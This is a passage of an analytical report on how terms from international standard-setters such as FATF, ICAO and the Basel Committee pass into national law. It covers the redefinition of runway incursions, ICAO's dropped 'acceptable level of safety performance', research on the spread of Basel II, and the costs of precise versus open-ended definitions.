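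Nicaragua does not fit this pattern, because its government adopted its powers in 2022, six years after FATF removed the sentence, and had been closing critical organisations since the protests of 2018. FATF's standards gave it a respectable justification for something it was already doing. RUSI adds that authoritarian governments have used other parts of FATF's system, which contain no such claim about their targets, to jail journalists, opposition leaders and business owners and freeze their accounts. Better wording in Recommendation 8 would not have protected those people.

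The wording still does harm in such countries. A government that can present a crackdown as an international obligation will meet less resistance abroad, and opponents of the law have to argue about terrorism before they can argue about rights. After 2016, opponents could at least show that FATF had asked for something else.

RUSI wants FATF to go beyond editing its standards and penalise governments that deliberately abuse them. Nicaragua would have been an obvious place to start, because it was on FATF's grey list when it passed the law. In June 2022 FATF expressed concern that Nicaragua might be misapplying the standards to suppress its non-profits, but in October it took the country off the list.

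## How does ICAO's vocabulary bind national aviation authorities?

FATF has no treaty behind its Recommendations, so it relies on grades and public lists. ICAO has the Chicago Convention, which makes its standards binding on every member state that does not opt out. Many states neither follow a standard in full nor report that they depart from it, even though the treaty should help ICAO's terms reach national law more reliably than FATF's. ICAO's best-known success with a single term, "runway incursion", came through a document that states can depart from without having to report it.

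### How a standard becomes binding

The opt-out under Article 38 of the Convention comes at the end of a long procedure. For the latest change to Annex 19, on safety management, ICAO's technical commission reviewed a draft in February 2023. ICAO asked its 193 member states for comments that April, and 83 replied. The Council adopted the text on 23 June 2025, and states had until 4 November to object. Only objections from a majority of all members could have stopped it, and ICAO took silence as assent, as it told governments in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). The change has applied since 26 November 2026.

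The new standard would bind even a government that voted against the change, unless that government notified ICAO of a difference. ICAO calls this "conditional binding force", because a standard binds a state except where the state has notified a difference. Article 38 gives states sixty days after an amendment to do this, but ICAO gave them sixteen months for this change.

States have to notify ICAO when their rules are stricter than the standard as well as when they are weaker, because a foreign pilot needs to know about a stricter rule before landing. The Basel Committee lets countries adopt stricter rules without any formality.

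The duty also covers definitions. Under Annex 19, for example, an injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within a week of the accident. A serious injury can make an event an "accident". If a country changed 48 hours to 72, it would record fewer accidents, and all its rules about accidents would differ from ICAO's, even those it had copied word for word. ICAO therefore asks states to check every standard in which a redefined term appears.

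### Which texts carry the duty

A definition has the same legal force as the text that uses it, and ICAO's texts vary a good deal in force.

| ICAO text | How ICAO issues it | Must a state notify ICAO of a difference? | Must it publish a significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ("shall") | The Council adopts it | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended practice ("should") | The Council adopts it | No, but ICAO urges it | Yes |
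| Procedures for air navigation services | The Council approves and recommends them | No | Yes |
| Notes, attachments and manuals | ICAO publishes them as explanation or guidance | No | No |

ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016), which defines "runway incursion," sets out procedures that controllers apply only once their government has put them into force.

ICAO reissues its technical instructions on dangerous goods every two years. The EU's 2012 regulation on air operations refers to the "latest effective edition", so each new edition applies automatically, whereas American law refers to a specific edition. ICAO's 2023–24 edition took effect in January 2023, but the US transport department did not adopt it until April 2024, so for fifteen months American law referred to an edition that ICAO had already replaced.

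The FAA used both methods in a single notice on runway safety. It copied ICAO's definition of a runway incursion word for word, so the FAA's text would not change if ICAO revised its definition. For collisions, the FAA referred its staff to the definition of an accident in Annex 13, on accident investigation, without giving a date or edition.

### What the audits found

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Auditors check whether a state has the necessary laws, trained inspectors, licensing and surveillance. The worldwide average score has been a little under 70% in recent years. The score measures a state's ability to supervise aviation, not whether its airlines and airports meet every standard, though a state without inspectors is unlikely to know whether they do.

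States have been poor at declaring differences between their own rules and ICAO's standards. In 2013 the Council told ICAO's Assembly in *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* that the situation "remains far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to declare differences had no effective procedure for finding them. Of the states audited, 52% had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO had also been amending its annexes so often that authorities struggled to keep up, and some provisions could be read in more than one way, especially after translation.

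ICAO was partly at fault. After an amendment became applicable, it took an average of 22 months, and in one case 45, to publish the differences that states had reported. By then the information was often out of date, which gave states less reason to report promptly. ICAO has since moved to electronic filing, but in its 2025 letter it still described the timeliness of notifications as not entirely satisfactory. The filing system is on a website restricted to governments, so airlines depend on what each country publishes itself.

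This makes it hard to tell why a state has filed no difference. Legally, the state has accepted the standard. It may have complied, or it may never have compared its law with ICAO's. The second case looks like mock compliance from outside, even if nobody intended to deceive.

The Convention sets no fine for failing to notify, and the stronger pressure comes from other states. Under Article 33, a country must recognise another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The FAA assesses foreign authorities against those standards, and if a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico was under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023. Like the threat to close London and New York to banks outside the first Basel accord, this pressure works because the country applying it has a market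 that others need.

### What counted as a runway incursion

Australian investigators who studied 857 runway incursions from 1997 to 2003 could not directly compare their rates with Canadian, European or American ones because the definitions differed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Analyzing Runway Incursion Severity Helps Identify Solutions* (2004). The FAA counted an event only if it created a collision hazard or brought something too close to an aircraft that was taking off, landing, or about to do either. Australia's definition was similar but also counted animals, which caused 5% of its incursions.

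Australia counted a kangaroo in front of a landing aircraft as a runway incursion, which ICAO's definition does not. The United States classified a truck crossing an empty runway without permission as only a "surface incident", but under ICAO's definition it is an incursion.

The investigators were able to compare severity by sorting Australian cases into the FAA's four categories. They also found that Australia had about twice as many incursions as the United States, even after considering the different definitions. They suspected that Australians might report more, a difference that a common definition cannot correct.

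The case for a common definition was mainly statistical. A paper for a 2003 ICAO conference pointed out that serious runway incursions are rare in any one country, so national data give analysts few cases to work with. A global database would give them more, but only if every country counted the same events as incursions.

### 2004 or 2005?

Sources disagree on when ICAO's definition took effect. An FAA notice gives 25 November 2005, and AIN's *Washington Report New Runway Incursion Rules* (2007), a trade press report on the FAA's change, also gives November 2005. But ICAO's *Fighting Runway Incursions* dates the definition's introduction to 2004. The *European Action Plan for the Prevention of Runway Incursions*, from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, gives November 2004, as does a timeline in the FAA's own 2009 report.

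The earlier year, 2004, is almost certainly right. Aviation authorities introduce operational changes on fixed Thursdays, 28 days apart. 25 November 2004 was one of those Thursdays, but 25 November 2005 was a Friday. The FAA probably got only the year wrong, and trade reporters seem to have repeated its mistake.

The FAA took nearly three years, until October 2007, to adopt a definition it had helped write, and another year to amend its standing order on runway safety.

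### The same runways, counted twice

Both totals exist for the three years that the FAA recounted. The first row below comes from its 2008 report and the others from its *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009).

| Fiscal year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incursions, old FAA definition | 327 | 330 | 370 | Not counted |
| Incursions, ICAO definition | 779 (estimate) | 816 (estimate) | 892 (estimate) | 1,009 |
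| Serious incursions (Categories A and B) | 29 | 31 | 24 | 25 |

In fiscal 2007, the new definition added 522 incursions and raised the rate from 6.1 to 14.6 per million take-offs and landings. None of the added incursions were serious, because they involved no other aircraft in conflict, and the FAA put them in Category D, the mildest. The FAA counts an incursion as serious if there was a significant chance of a collision or a crew narrowly avoided one.

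The line between the two milder categories seems to have moved as well. Category C made up 25% of incursions in 2004–07 under the old rules and 38% in 2005–08 under the new ones, although the newly counted events belonged in D. Some events with another aircraft nearby but little chance of a collision, which used to be D, must have become C. Part of the apparent worsening in Category C therefore came from reclassification.

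The new classification also has a separate class for accidents, but the FAA did not use it consistently. In 2008 a business jet hit a mower at Reading, Pennsylvania, after both had received clearance to enter the runway. The collision seriously damaged the jet's wing but injured nobody. The FAA listed it under Category A, which now means that a crew narrowly avoided a collision.

Besides comparable data, the FAA gained information about more mistakes, since a pilot who wanders onto an empty runway has made the same error as one who does so in front of a landing airliner. The 24 or 25 serious cases a year are too few to learn much from on their own.

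The change of definition broke the series. The old and new totals are not comparable, and the recount under the new definition goes back only to 2005. The FAA reported that incursions rose by 13% between 2007 and 2008, but the 2007 figure is an estimate and the 2008 figure is an actual count. The rise was probably real, since incursions had also risen the year before, by 12% under the old definition and 9% under the new one. Still, the change made the trend hardest to read in the year when the FAA was trying to find out whether its new safety campaign was working.

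Two things limited the damage. Controllers already had to report every surface incident at airports with towers, and the FAA picked out the incursions afterwards, so it could reclassify the old reports under the new definition. A regulator that had collected only the events its definition named could not have done this, and nor could an authority that collected AI incident reports that way. The FAA had also set its performance targets for serious incursions only, so the new definition did not affect its 2008 result, which met the target with 0.43 per million operations against a limit of 0.51.

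Amendment 12 to ICAO's Annex 13 has since classed Category A runway incursions as serious incidents, which states have to report and investigate. ICAO had tried out the vocabulary in its procedures before attaching heavier duties to the worst cases.

### An acceptable level of safety

ICAO gave "acceptable level of safety" a stronger legal position than "runway incursion", but with much worse results. Annex 11, on air traffic services, already used the phrase in the 2000s. ICAO's safety management manual explained it as the safety goals of an authority, an airline or another service provider, meaning the minimum the authority would accept. Annex 19, which has applied since November 2013, changed the phrase to "acceptable level of safety performance" and required every state to establish one for its civil aviation system.

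The duty was in a standard, but the term was defined only in the manual, which is guidance. ICAO could therefore change the meaning of a binding term without the Council adopting anything. The edition of the manual current until 2018 defined the term as the "minimum level of safety performance" of a country's civil aviation or of a single service provider, expressed through indicators and targets. The fourth edition, published in 2018, dropped "minimum" and the reference to service providers, and defined the term as the level that state authorities agree should be achieved.

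In October 2018, more than 50 states told an ICAO conference that they understood the purpose of the term "acceptable level of safety" but not how to apply it. They included Australia, Brazil, Canada, Singapore and all the members of the EU, so inexperience does not explain the difficulty. Their paper, *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety* (2018), uses an example from the manual in which a state has targets for six indicators. The states asked whether missing one target would make the state's aviation as a whole unacceptable and, if not, how many it would have to miss and whether some should count for more than others. Neither Annex 19 nor the manual's definition answered these questions.

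Some states avoided the arithmetic by choosing a single indicator, such as the number of accidents or deaths. They then had to announce how many were acceptable, which ministers are reluctant to do. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's web page *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance* avoids this problem by setting the level at no commercial air transport accidents that cause deaths or serious injuries, and no deaths or serious injuries to third parties. This is clear and easy to defend in public, but it is more a goal than a minimum, because one fatal crash would make the whole system unacceptable.

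Other states treated the term as a process of periodically reviewing their indicators and judging whether the results were good enough. The states acknowledge in their paper that this leaves the main question unanswered, since a state could carry out every review and still be unable to say what its acceptable level was. It would also be hard for that state to tell whether it had a difference to notify under Article 38, because that depends on knowing what compliance would look like.

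ICAO and its members tried explaining the term before they gave it up. In May 2021 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued guidance for European authorities and industry. That November, ICAO's *Consolidated Amendment Proposals for Annex 19* (2021) reported that ICAO's safety management panel had found states interpreting the term inconsistently and wanted to remove it. The panel also warned that numerical targets could encourage people to behave badly just to hit the number.

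The same panel had a similar problem with a requirement that safety systems be "commensurate with size and complexity". ICAO meant the phrase to reassure small operators that they could comply, but some took it as permission to leave out parts of the system. ICAO explained it in the manual, on a website and at workshops, but questions continued. The panel proposed deleting the phrase from the standard for service providers and listing the relevant factors in a note.

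The amendment that took effect on 26 November 2026 removes the acceptable level of safety performance from Annex 19, thirteen years after the annex first applied and eight years after the states complained. States must now choose indicators, add qualitative evidence as needed and set targets "where appropriate". An auditor can check whether a state has done these things, which makes the new standard easier to apply. It also requires less, because a state no longer has to declare how safe its aviation system ought to be, which was both the useful and the awkward part of the old term.

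ICAO's Annex 19 still defines "safety" as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", but no standard now requires a government to quantify that level. Some states will have to amend their regulations to remove the old term, and ICAO expects authorities and industry to need two to five years to learn to use its replacement.

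## How fast do terms move from guidance into law?

The FAA took three years to adopt ICAO's term "runway incursion", and ICAO took eight years to drop one of its own terms, "acceptable level of safety performance", after its members complained. A term can enter its first national law quickly, reach most countries slowly, and take longer still to earn a good grade from foreign reviewers. It can then be very hard to change. The table gives the timing of these four events for eight terms. The dates of first laws come mostly from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, so another country may have been quicker.

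| Term and date of the international text | First binding law | Law in most countries | Passed peer review | Known fault corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, July 1988 | Deadline of end-1992 (4 years) | Late 1990s (about 10 years) | No programme until 2011 | Hybrids: October 1998 to December 2010 (12 years) |
| Common Equity Tier 1, December 2010 | January 2014, EU and US (3 years) | No figure | December 2014, EU (4 years) | EU waiver for insurers: known since 2014, still in force |
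| Financial benchmark, July 2013 | 2016, EU (3 years) | No figure | No figure | Scope: October 2023 to January 2026 (2 years) |
| Virtual asset service provider, October 2018 | 2019, UK (1 year) | 2026, counting bans (under 8 years) | 52 of 149 by April 2026 | Unclear scope: raised in 2020, wording unchanged |
| 25% ownership threshold, February 2012 | 2005, EU (7 years before FATF's text) | No figure | No figure | Doubts: 2005 to July 2027 (22 years), and only in part |
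| Non-profits "particularly vulnerable", 2001 | No figure | No figure | No figure | 2014 to 2016 (2 years), in FATF's text only |
| Runway incursion, November 2004 | October 2007, US (3 years) | No figure | No figure | None known |
| Acceptable level of safety performance, November 2013 | Binding on states at once, by treaty | At once, on paper | No figure | October 2018 to November 2026 (8 years) |

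The 2026 date for virtual assets is based on 116 of 205 jurisdictions (57%), made up of 95 that told FATF they required a licence or registration and 21 with outright bans.

### What the dates have in common

Where dates are available, binding law usually followed the guidance within about three years. The type of procedure seems to matter less than one might expect. The FAA could act by issuing a notice, yet it took as long as the European Parliament and Council took to legislate on benchmarks. A scandal or crisis may matter more, since the EU regulated benchmarks after the LIBOR fines and left credit rating agencies to IOSCO's voluntary code until the financial crisis.

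Correcting faulty wording takes longer. The last column of the table covers only the time taken to fix a fault once it was noticed. Including the time it took to notice, the faulty wording lasted about 10 years for the EU's benchmark rules, 13 for ICAO's safety term, 15 for FATF's sentence and 22 for the gap in Tier 1.

How quickly a fault in a term is fixed probably depends on who loses from it. European banks and funds stood to lose access to foreign benchmarks, so they had a strong reason to press for a change, and they got one fairly quickly. The faults that gave banks cheap hybrid capital and fewer owners to identify lasted much longer. ICAO's safety term does not fit this explanation, because it survived for eight years after complaints from the governments that could vote to remove it. Eight terms are too few to settle the question.

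### Basel II outside the Basel Committee

The dates show how long adoption took but not why countries adopted the terms. For example, the Basel Committee had no means of enforcing its 1988 accord on non-member countries, but by the late 1990s the accord was the basis for bank regulation in more than 100 of them, according to *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019).

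Jones and Zeitz studied its successor, Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004 and expected its own members to apply by 2007. Basel II is a harder case to explain because nobody campaigned for every country to adopt it, as the IMF and the World Bank had done for the first accord. Its drafters had designed it for large international banks with complicated businesses, it was expensive to apply, and its value to developing countries was doubtful.

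They divided Basel II into ten components, such as the simple method of measuring credit risk or the rules on disclosure, and counted how many each of 100 jurisdictions had adopted. Most of the data came from surveys that the Financial Stability Institute, a training body for supervisors, sent to regulators between 2012 and 2015. By 2015, eleven years into Basel II, 71 of the 100 had adopted at least one component, but the average was only 3.5 of the ten. How fast Basel II spread therefore depends on whether partial adoption counts.

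Jones and Zeitz argue that regulators follow the particular countries they deal with. In 2008 Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had made good progress with the Basel standards. Colombia had adopted six components of the standards. Madagascar's banks came from France, Mauritius and Mali, and it had adopted one.

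To test this more widely, they used a spatial lag model, a regression in which one country's choice depends partly on the choices of the countries connected to it. For each kind of connection, they averaged the number of components that the connected countries had adopted the year before. If a country's banks have branches in three countries that had adopted two, four and nine components, the average is five. The model estimates how many more components the country would have adopted if the average had been six.

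| Connection | Which countries count as connected | Effect in 2008 (96 countries) | Effect in 2013 (65 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign banks entering | Those banks' home countries | Not significant | Not quite significant |
| Own banks abroad | Countries where they operate | 0.57 | Not significant |
| Networks of bank supervisors | Fellow members of at least one of 12 networks | 1.09 | Not significant |
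| Competition for investment | Countries with the same credit rating | Not significant | 0.28 |
| Trade | Main trading partners | Not significant | Not significant |

Each figure is the number of extra components a country adopts for each additional component in the average of the countries it is connected to. The figures come from models that include all five connections and control for region, corruption, democracy, recent IMF programmes and the size of the financial sector. Jones and Zeitz included trade to check whether countries simply copy whoever they do business with. If they did, trade should also have had an effect, but in the main models it did not.

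Countries also adopted more of Basel II if they had larger financial sectors, less corruption and a few dominant banks. A typical difference in any one of these went with a difference of 0.6 to 1 in the number of components adopted, about the same as for a typical difference in the connected countries' choices.

The results changed between 2008 and 2013 partly because the sample of countries changed. Brazil, China, South Korea and others dropped out when they joined the Basel Committee in 2009, leaving mostly smaller economies with fewer banks abroad. This explanation is sensible, but it also means no single connection explains adoption in both years.

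The figure of 1.09 for supervisors' networks is suspiciously high. Read literally, it means that a country responds to its peers by more than the full amount of their change, so countries in such a network would keep pushing each other upwards. Some of the effect probably comes from things the members share that the model does not measure, such as the same training courses or consultants. When Jones and Zeitz ran models designed to reduce this bias, the network effect remained but the effect of having banks abroad disappeared, which they attribute to the different set of countries those models require.

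### Terrorist financing and FATF's lists

Countries were slow to adopt FATF's standard on terrorist financing until they came under strong pressure to do so. In a February 2023 talk at the University of California's Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that fewer than ten countries had criminalised terrorist financing in 2001. Despite the political will that followed the September 11 attacks, only about 20 had strong laws against it by 2009, but more than 100 did by 2015.

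FATF began publishing its lists in their present form in February 2010. According to Morse, almost every listed country had a strong law within five years, compared with about 25% of the others. Listed countries were eight times as likely to pass one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, were slower than some listed countries.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls the mechanism "market enforcement". International banks have to check risky customers more closely, and FATF's list is a convenient measure of a country's risk, so payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive. Local banks then lobby their own government for stricter rules, which banks do not often do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad pushed for stricter rules.

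Comparing listed and unlisted countries needs some care, because FATF lists those with the worst gaps. It also tells each listed country what it must fix to get off the list, so passing a new law is close to a condition for removal. That makes the near-100% figure less surprising, but it does not explain why so little happened before 2010, when the gaps were just as large.

Researchers disagree about how much listing costs. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found that grey-listing reduces inflows of money by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, that is $650 million to $1.3 billion. The effect is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After FATF removes a country from the list, the country recovers only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because foreign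 banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

Earlier studies, which Lagarda and Verastegui review, often found that listing had little or no effect. One reason is that banks may react during the evaluation, months before the listing, so a before-and-after comparison misses part of the effect. Another is that the results depend on which countries researchers include. Morse estimated from the ten listed countries with complete data that listing cuts cross-border bank lending by about 14%, but the effect is not statistically significant in a sample with all 47.

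The spread of a term may depend less on the actual cost of a listing than on the cost ministers expect. A finance minister who believes that a listing will drive investors away has reason to pass the law, even if that belief is exaggerated.

### Coercion, competition, imitation or learning?

Political scientists usually offer four explanations for why governments copy one another's rules. Powerful countries or lenders may coerce them, or governments may compete for investment, imitate countries they respect, or learn from evidence that a rule works. These explanations overlap but predict different patterns of adoption.

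If coercion is the cause, adoption should follow pressure. Coercion fits the jump in terrorist financing laws after 2010 better than imitation or learning, which had both been possible since 2001. It does not fit Basel II, which the IMF advised Belize against adopting but urged on francophone West Africa. Jones and Zeitz also found that their results held after allowing for IMF programmes. They see little evidence that states pressured one another into adopting financial standards other than FATF's, for which they cite Sharman's 2008 work on money-laundering laws in developing countries. IMF involvement does help explain the spread of the first Basel accord.

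Countries may adopt standards to gain or keep access to foreign markets, a motive that falls between coercion and competition. The Federal Reserve can license a foreign bank only if its home country supervises it comprehensively, and in the 2000s American and European regulators used Basel standards as a reference point for judging this. South Korea and Taiwan adopted the first accord partly because they feared that their banks would be shut out of foreign markets. Jones and Zeitz could not test this motive for Basel II because they had no data on where banks were planning to expand.

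The 2013 results support the explanation that countries adopt Basel rules to compete for investment, since countries adopted about as much of Basel II as others with the same credit rating. Rating agencies encourage this competition. Fitch, for instance, criticised Colombia for trailing its international peers on Basel III. But countries with the same credit rating are alike in many ways, so their similar choices do not prove that they were competing.

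Imitation and learning are the hardest to tell apart, since both lead regulators to follow their peers. The timing suggests imitation, because other countries went on adopting Basel II even though there was little experience of it in operation in 2008 and the financial crisis then discredited parts of it. Regulators also have a personal reason to imitate, since after a bank failure it is easier to defend having followed international practice than having experimented. But most adopters took the simpler components, and countries with deep financial sectors took more, which suggests that regulators gave some thought to what would suit them.

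The cause therefore probably depends on the standard. FATF's terms spread with the help of a public penalty, and Basel's spread mostly through professional contacts and concern for reputation. Neither process selects for good definitions, and Jones and Zeitz warn that the same incentives can lead regulators to adopt standards that do not suit their countries, even when international experts advise them to be selective.

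### What the counts leave out

All these studies count laws, because counting laws is easier than measuring how they are applied. Nershi (2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked documents and field experiments show that banks often fail to check their customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government in that position would still look like a quick adopter if judged only by the dates of its laws.

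Jones and Zeitz acknowledge that their data measure formal adoption and may not reflect compliance. The data also come from regulators' own answers, although spot checks against national rules showed that these were generally accurate.

Even if a country fully applied a law, that would not show the law works. Morse said that countries with comprehensive terrorist financing laws later had fewer and less deadly attacks, but that they may also have been taking other precautions. There is no good measure of money laundering, so nobody can say whether the countries that adopted FATF's terms fastest now have less of it.

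Researchers also tend to study terms that spread, such as those in Basel II and FATF's standards, because a term that governments ignored leaves few laws to find and no survey to analyse. The times in the table therefore describe successful terms and will be too short for terms in general. Jones and Zeitz also left out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, partly for lack of data, which excludes several offshore financial centres.

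## Do loose definitions harden badly?

How fast a term spreads and how many countries adopt it don't show whether its definition is good. Several widely adopted terms were loosely defined, and some of them did harm, but looseness alone was not enough to cause it. IOSCO's broad definition of a benchmark, for example, caused little trouble until the EU attached licences and fines to a similar one.

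The record better supports the narrower claim that a loose definition does harm when legislators attach duties to it before anyone has settled what it covers. The harm lasts when the people who notice it cannot change the text. By contrast, ICAO settled on one meaning of "runway incursion" before national authorities adopted the term, and nobody has since found a serious fault in the wording.

### Five kinds of looseness

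| Kind of looseness | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | Basel's "internationally active banks" | The EU applied the rules to about 8,000 banks, while American regulators set size thresholds |
| Open-ended term | ICAO's "acceptable level of safety performance" | More than 50 states did not know how to apply it |
| Figure given as an example | FATF's 25% ownership stake | Banks cited it as the international norm when legislators proposed a lower figure |
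| Factual claim inside a standard | FATF's "particularly vulnerable" non-profits | Some governments gave charities the same reporting duties as banks |
| Excessive scope | The EU's "benchmark" | Nearly 90% of licensed providers offered only minor benchmarks |

Only the undefined term and the open-ended term are vague. A small share index was clearly a benchmark under EU law, and FATF's sentence about non-profits was also clear. Both texts covered too much, and more precise wording would not have fixed that.

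"Internationally active", the undefined term, did the least damage of the five because disagreement over its meaning rarely put anyone in breach. The gap in the first Basel accord that let Japanese banks rely on deferred tax assets did much more damage.

### What keeps a fault in place

*Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for American policymakers on legal definitions of artificial intelligence, draws on interviews with legislative staff. It reports that drafters often reused definitions wholesale or with light changes, even in laws with very different aims, and could see little of the assumptions behind the original wording. India's notice on virtual assets also copied a slip in FATF's text.

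Foreign assessors then check the national law against the international standard. A government that keeps the international wording has nothing to explain, but one that improves on it has to show that its version is equivalent. Reviews can also reveal faults in the standard itself. The Basel Committee's 2014 review of the EU lists in an annex the points on which the Committee needed to give further guidance. But it was up to the Committee to act on the list, and the EU's grade did not depend on whether it did.

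Firms that have paid to build their systems around a definition may also prefer it to a new one, even if they opposed the rule at first. Newman and Posner's *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation* describes a related effect, in which soft law influences domestic political contests over time, and uses it to explain why American and European regulators had such similar preferences before the financial crisis.

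Other laws may also borrow the term, as happened with the EU's definition of a benchmark, and a change then affects them too.

The political scientists Abraham Newman and David Bach argue that soft law becomes more certain and durable, but less flexible, once it is part of domestic law. One of their cases is the international accounting standards written by a private body, the International Accounting Standards Board. The EU has required listed companies to use them since 2005. *In Defense of Soft Law Accounting Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises their argument that EU endorsement, together with support in large markets such as Germany and the United Kingdom, sped up adoption even outside the EU. But the EU endorses each new or revised standard separately, so a correction by the Board does not change European law until the Commission acts.

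The other case is close-out netting, which applies when a trading partner goes bankrupt. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, explains that the parties' contracts end and their combined value becomes a single payment, due at once. Suppose a bank owes a failed firm 100 on one contract, and the firm owes the bank 90 on another. If the firm's creditors recover 30% of what they are owed, then without netting the bank pays 100 and gets back 27, a net cost of 73. With netting it pays 10. Netting therefore leaves the bank 63 better off and the firm's other creditors with 63 less to share.

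A lot of money therefore depends on which contracts a netting law covers. In a working paper, UNIDROIT counted about 40 jurisdictions that recognised netting in insolvency and found that their laws differed significantly in scope and effects. Johnson (2015), in *The Case Against Close-Out Netting*, calls netting a pillar of financial law in developed countries, although both the practice and the term were essentially unknown a few decades earlier. He also warns against assuming that close-out netting is prudent because older and simpler ways of offsetting debts are sound.

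Traders developed netting in their contracts, and the law followed. *Insolvency Close-out Netting* (Muscat, 2020), which compares English, French and American law, starts from the position that the law should recognise a netting clause "in accordance with its terms". Legislators who took that approach let whoever drafted the contracts decide much of the scope. After the financial crisis, public bodies pressed for limits, because a rush to cancel contracts can wreck an attempt to rescue a failing bank. Legislators then withdrew part of the recognition they had given, but it took a global crisis to bring this about, and most of the protection survived.

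### When a vague term is the better choice

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives reasons to doubt that drafters should always settle a term's meaning first. It compares "rules", whose content lawmakers fix before people act, with "standards", whose content a court or official supplies afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (Kaplow's "standard" has nothing to do with the texts of standard-setting bodies, so "open-ended term" is clearer here.) Rules usually cost more to write, but open-ended terms cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Precise terms are therefore better when many similar cases arise, and open-ended terms are better when cases are rare.

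Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose a precise definition costs $2 million in studies and consultation, and each firm can then find out for $1,000 whether it is covered. An open-ended definition costs $200,000 to write, but each firm pays $4,000 for legal advice and has a one in fifty chance of a dispute that costs $100,000, so the average cost per firm is $4,000 + 0.02 × $100,000 = $6,000.

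| | Precise definition | Open-ended definition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per firm | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Total for 40 firms | $2,040,000 | $440,000 |
| Total for 2,000 firms | $4,000,000 | $12,200,000 |

A precise definition costs $1.8 million more to draft than an open-ended term but saves each firm $5,000, so the two cost the same at 360 firms. A small country with 40 such firms should choose the open-ended term.

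If 50 countries with 40 firms each adopt the same text, however, it covers 2,000 firms. The total cost is $4 million if one international body writes the precise definition once, and $102 million if each country writes its own. This is a strong argument for defining terms internationally and precisely.

The precise definition saves $8.2 million compared with the open-ended one only if it is right the first time. If the drafters understand the subject poorly, they may have to start again, which would cost another $2 million plus $10,000 for each firm to rebuild its systems, or $22 million in all. The precise definition is therefore the worse choice if the chance of a rewrite is above 8.2 ÷ 22, or about 37%. In a field that changes quickly, the chance could easily be that high.

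Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. He also separates precision from simplicity, which helps with beneficial ownership. A 25% threshold is a simple rule, and Liberia's version, with its fallback for companies where nobody reaches the threshold, is more complicated. Both specify in advance who counts as a beneficial owner, so a legislator who finds the simple rule too crude can adopt a more complicated rule instead of a vague one.

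Loose definitions have other advantages. Dozens of governments can sign a text that each reads slightly differently, when a more precise one might have ended the talks. Firms can also design around an exact boundary, as bankers did with hybrid securities. And a precise term can go out of date. Adams and colleagues give the example of early American telecommunications law, which its drafters built around voice calls on dedicated circuits. When networks that send data in packets appeared, nobody could easily say how the law classified them.

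For the terms in this record, the number of cases seems to matter about as Kaplow would expect. Banks check the ownership of companies millions of times, so they want a number. By contrast, only 193 states set an acceptable level of safety performance, each for itself, so an open-ended phrase looks like less work than a precise definition. But Kaplow's argument assumes that someone eventually gives the phrase content, as courts do for "reasonable speed" one case at a time, in rulings that later drivers can learn from. No court or panel was doing this for ICAO's phrase, so the phrase failed, and states understood it no better after years of use.

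### Mock compliance in East Asia

Loose definitions can also help a government appear to comply. After the financial crisis of 1997–98, most East Asian governments promised to adopt international standards for banking, accounting and corporate governance. In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards*, Walter (2004) examined how many had done so in practice.

He identified four points at which compliance can fail. A parliament may not pass the law. A government may choose not to enforce it strictly, which he calls regulatory forbearance. An agency may lack the skill or will to apply it, or may be corrupt. Firms may ignore it. Outsiders find it hard to tell the last three apart, and a government that has promised reforms to the IMF has a strong incentive to blame its agencies or its banks for any failure.

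Walter expected the gap between formal and real compliance to be widest where a standard is expensive for firms and hard for outsiders to check. The IMF's standard for publishing economic statistics is neither, and the IMF posts whether each country meets it. Eight of the ten major East Asian economies met it by the end of 2003. None of the ten had fully adopted international or American accounting standards, though several had adopted parts of them.

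Bank capital was expensive to raise and hard to check. In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries said they had adopted Basel's 8% minimum. Walter compared banks' official capital ratios in early 2002 with the grades the rating agency Moody's gave them in March 2003. The grades rated each bank's financial strength without government help, from A (strongest) to E (weakest).

| Country | Average official capital ratio | Moody's grade |
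|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

On paper, Indonesian and Thai banks were better capitalised than American ones, partly because the first Basel accord barely specified when a bank must recognise a bad loan. Unrecognised losses inflate reported capital. From April 2000, Thai banks could return some restructured loans to normal status immediately, while American banks had to wait for six months of repayments. Thai banks could also value collateral at its price under "normal market conditions", although the country was still recovering from a property crash.

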